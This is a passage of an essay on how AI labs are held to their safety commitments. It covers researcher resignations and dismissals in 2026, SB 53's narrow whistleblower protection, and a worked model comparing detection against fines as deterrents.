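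Employees know more about a company than any evaluator does. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of researching model training there and at OpenAI, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. State of AI recounts that he called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. The head of Anthropic's safeguards research had resigned in February, writing in a letter that the world was in peril.

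Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low, which many headlines left out. Anthropic had not officially responded when State of AI published its account on the day of Hubinger's reply. A publicity stunt before the share sale, which some sceptics suspected, seems unlikely because underwriters don't want to hear shortly before a listing that their client has no plan for its most serious risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a humorous draft of the risk factors that might follow.

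Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's whole strategy but didn't accuse the company of hiding an accident or breaking a rule, so a regulator had nothing to investigate. The resignation also had no visible effect on the share sale two months later. Hubinger's reply may have had more effect, because it put a senior employee's view on the record just as lawyers were deciding how to describe the same risk. The company let him say it and keep his job, which is some evidence that it tolerates dissent.

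A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" in which the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

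Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on. A lab has good reasons to control information that could help thieves or competitors, and evaluators' access depends on everyone respecting those limits. But an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR will probably be more careful about what to tell METR, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Five weeks later, OpenAI gave METR and three other groups access to its offices, and these groups will learn less if OpenAI's staff are nervous.

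SB 53 gives whistleblowers only narrow protection. It forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not count as a protected employee.

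### Detection and penalty

| Check | What it can see | What it can impose | What it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | Checkable claims about products | Orders, cancelled contracts | Penalty |
| Securities law | Filings, then internal records once a suit goes ahead | Billions of dollars in damages | Penalty |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | $1 million per violation | Detection, slightly |
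| EU AI Act | Confidential reports and documents | Up to 3% of revenue | Penalty |
| Outside evaluators | Internal data and private risk reports | Bad publicity | Detection |
| The trust and the board | What managers and evaluators show them | New directors or a new chief executive | Penalty |
| Staff | Almost everything in their own area | Resignation and publicity | Detection |

The earlier condition for honesty shows how much each kind of check is worth. If a lab that is caught must also pay a fine or damages of F, the reputation premium it needs to stay honest becomes

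P ≥ r × (S / d − F) / f

As before, S is the saving from cutting safety work, d the chance that the cut is discovered, f the share of the premium the lab loses if it is, and r the discount rate. The table uses the earlier invented figures of $2 billion for S, 20% for f and 10% for r.

| Chance of discovery | Fine | Premium needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 million | Almost $10 billion |
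| 10% | $1 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 40% | None | $2.5 billion |
| 40% | $1 billion | $2 billion |

On these figures, raising the chance of discovery to 40% deters a lab far more than a $1 billion fine does. Evaluators and outspoken staff may therefore restrain a lab more than a regulator with strong powers but little information.

The result depends on customers reacting to what evaluators find. If nobody stops buying over harm to outsiders, the fine alone has to offset what the company saves, so it must be at least the saving divided by the chance of discovery (S / d). For a $2 billion saving, that is $20 billion at a 10% chance of discovery and $5 billion at 40%. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the largest fine the European Commission could impose for such a failure would be about $2 billion, which would offset the saving only if discovery were certain.
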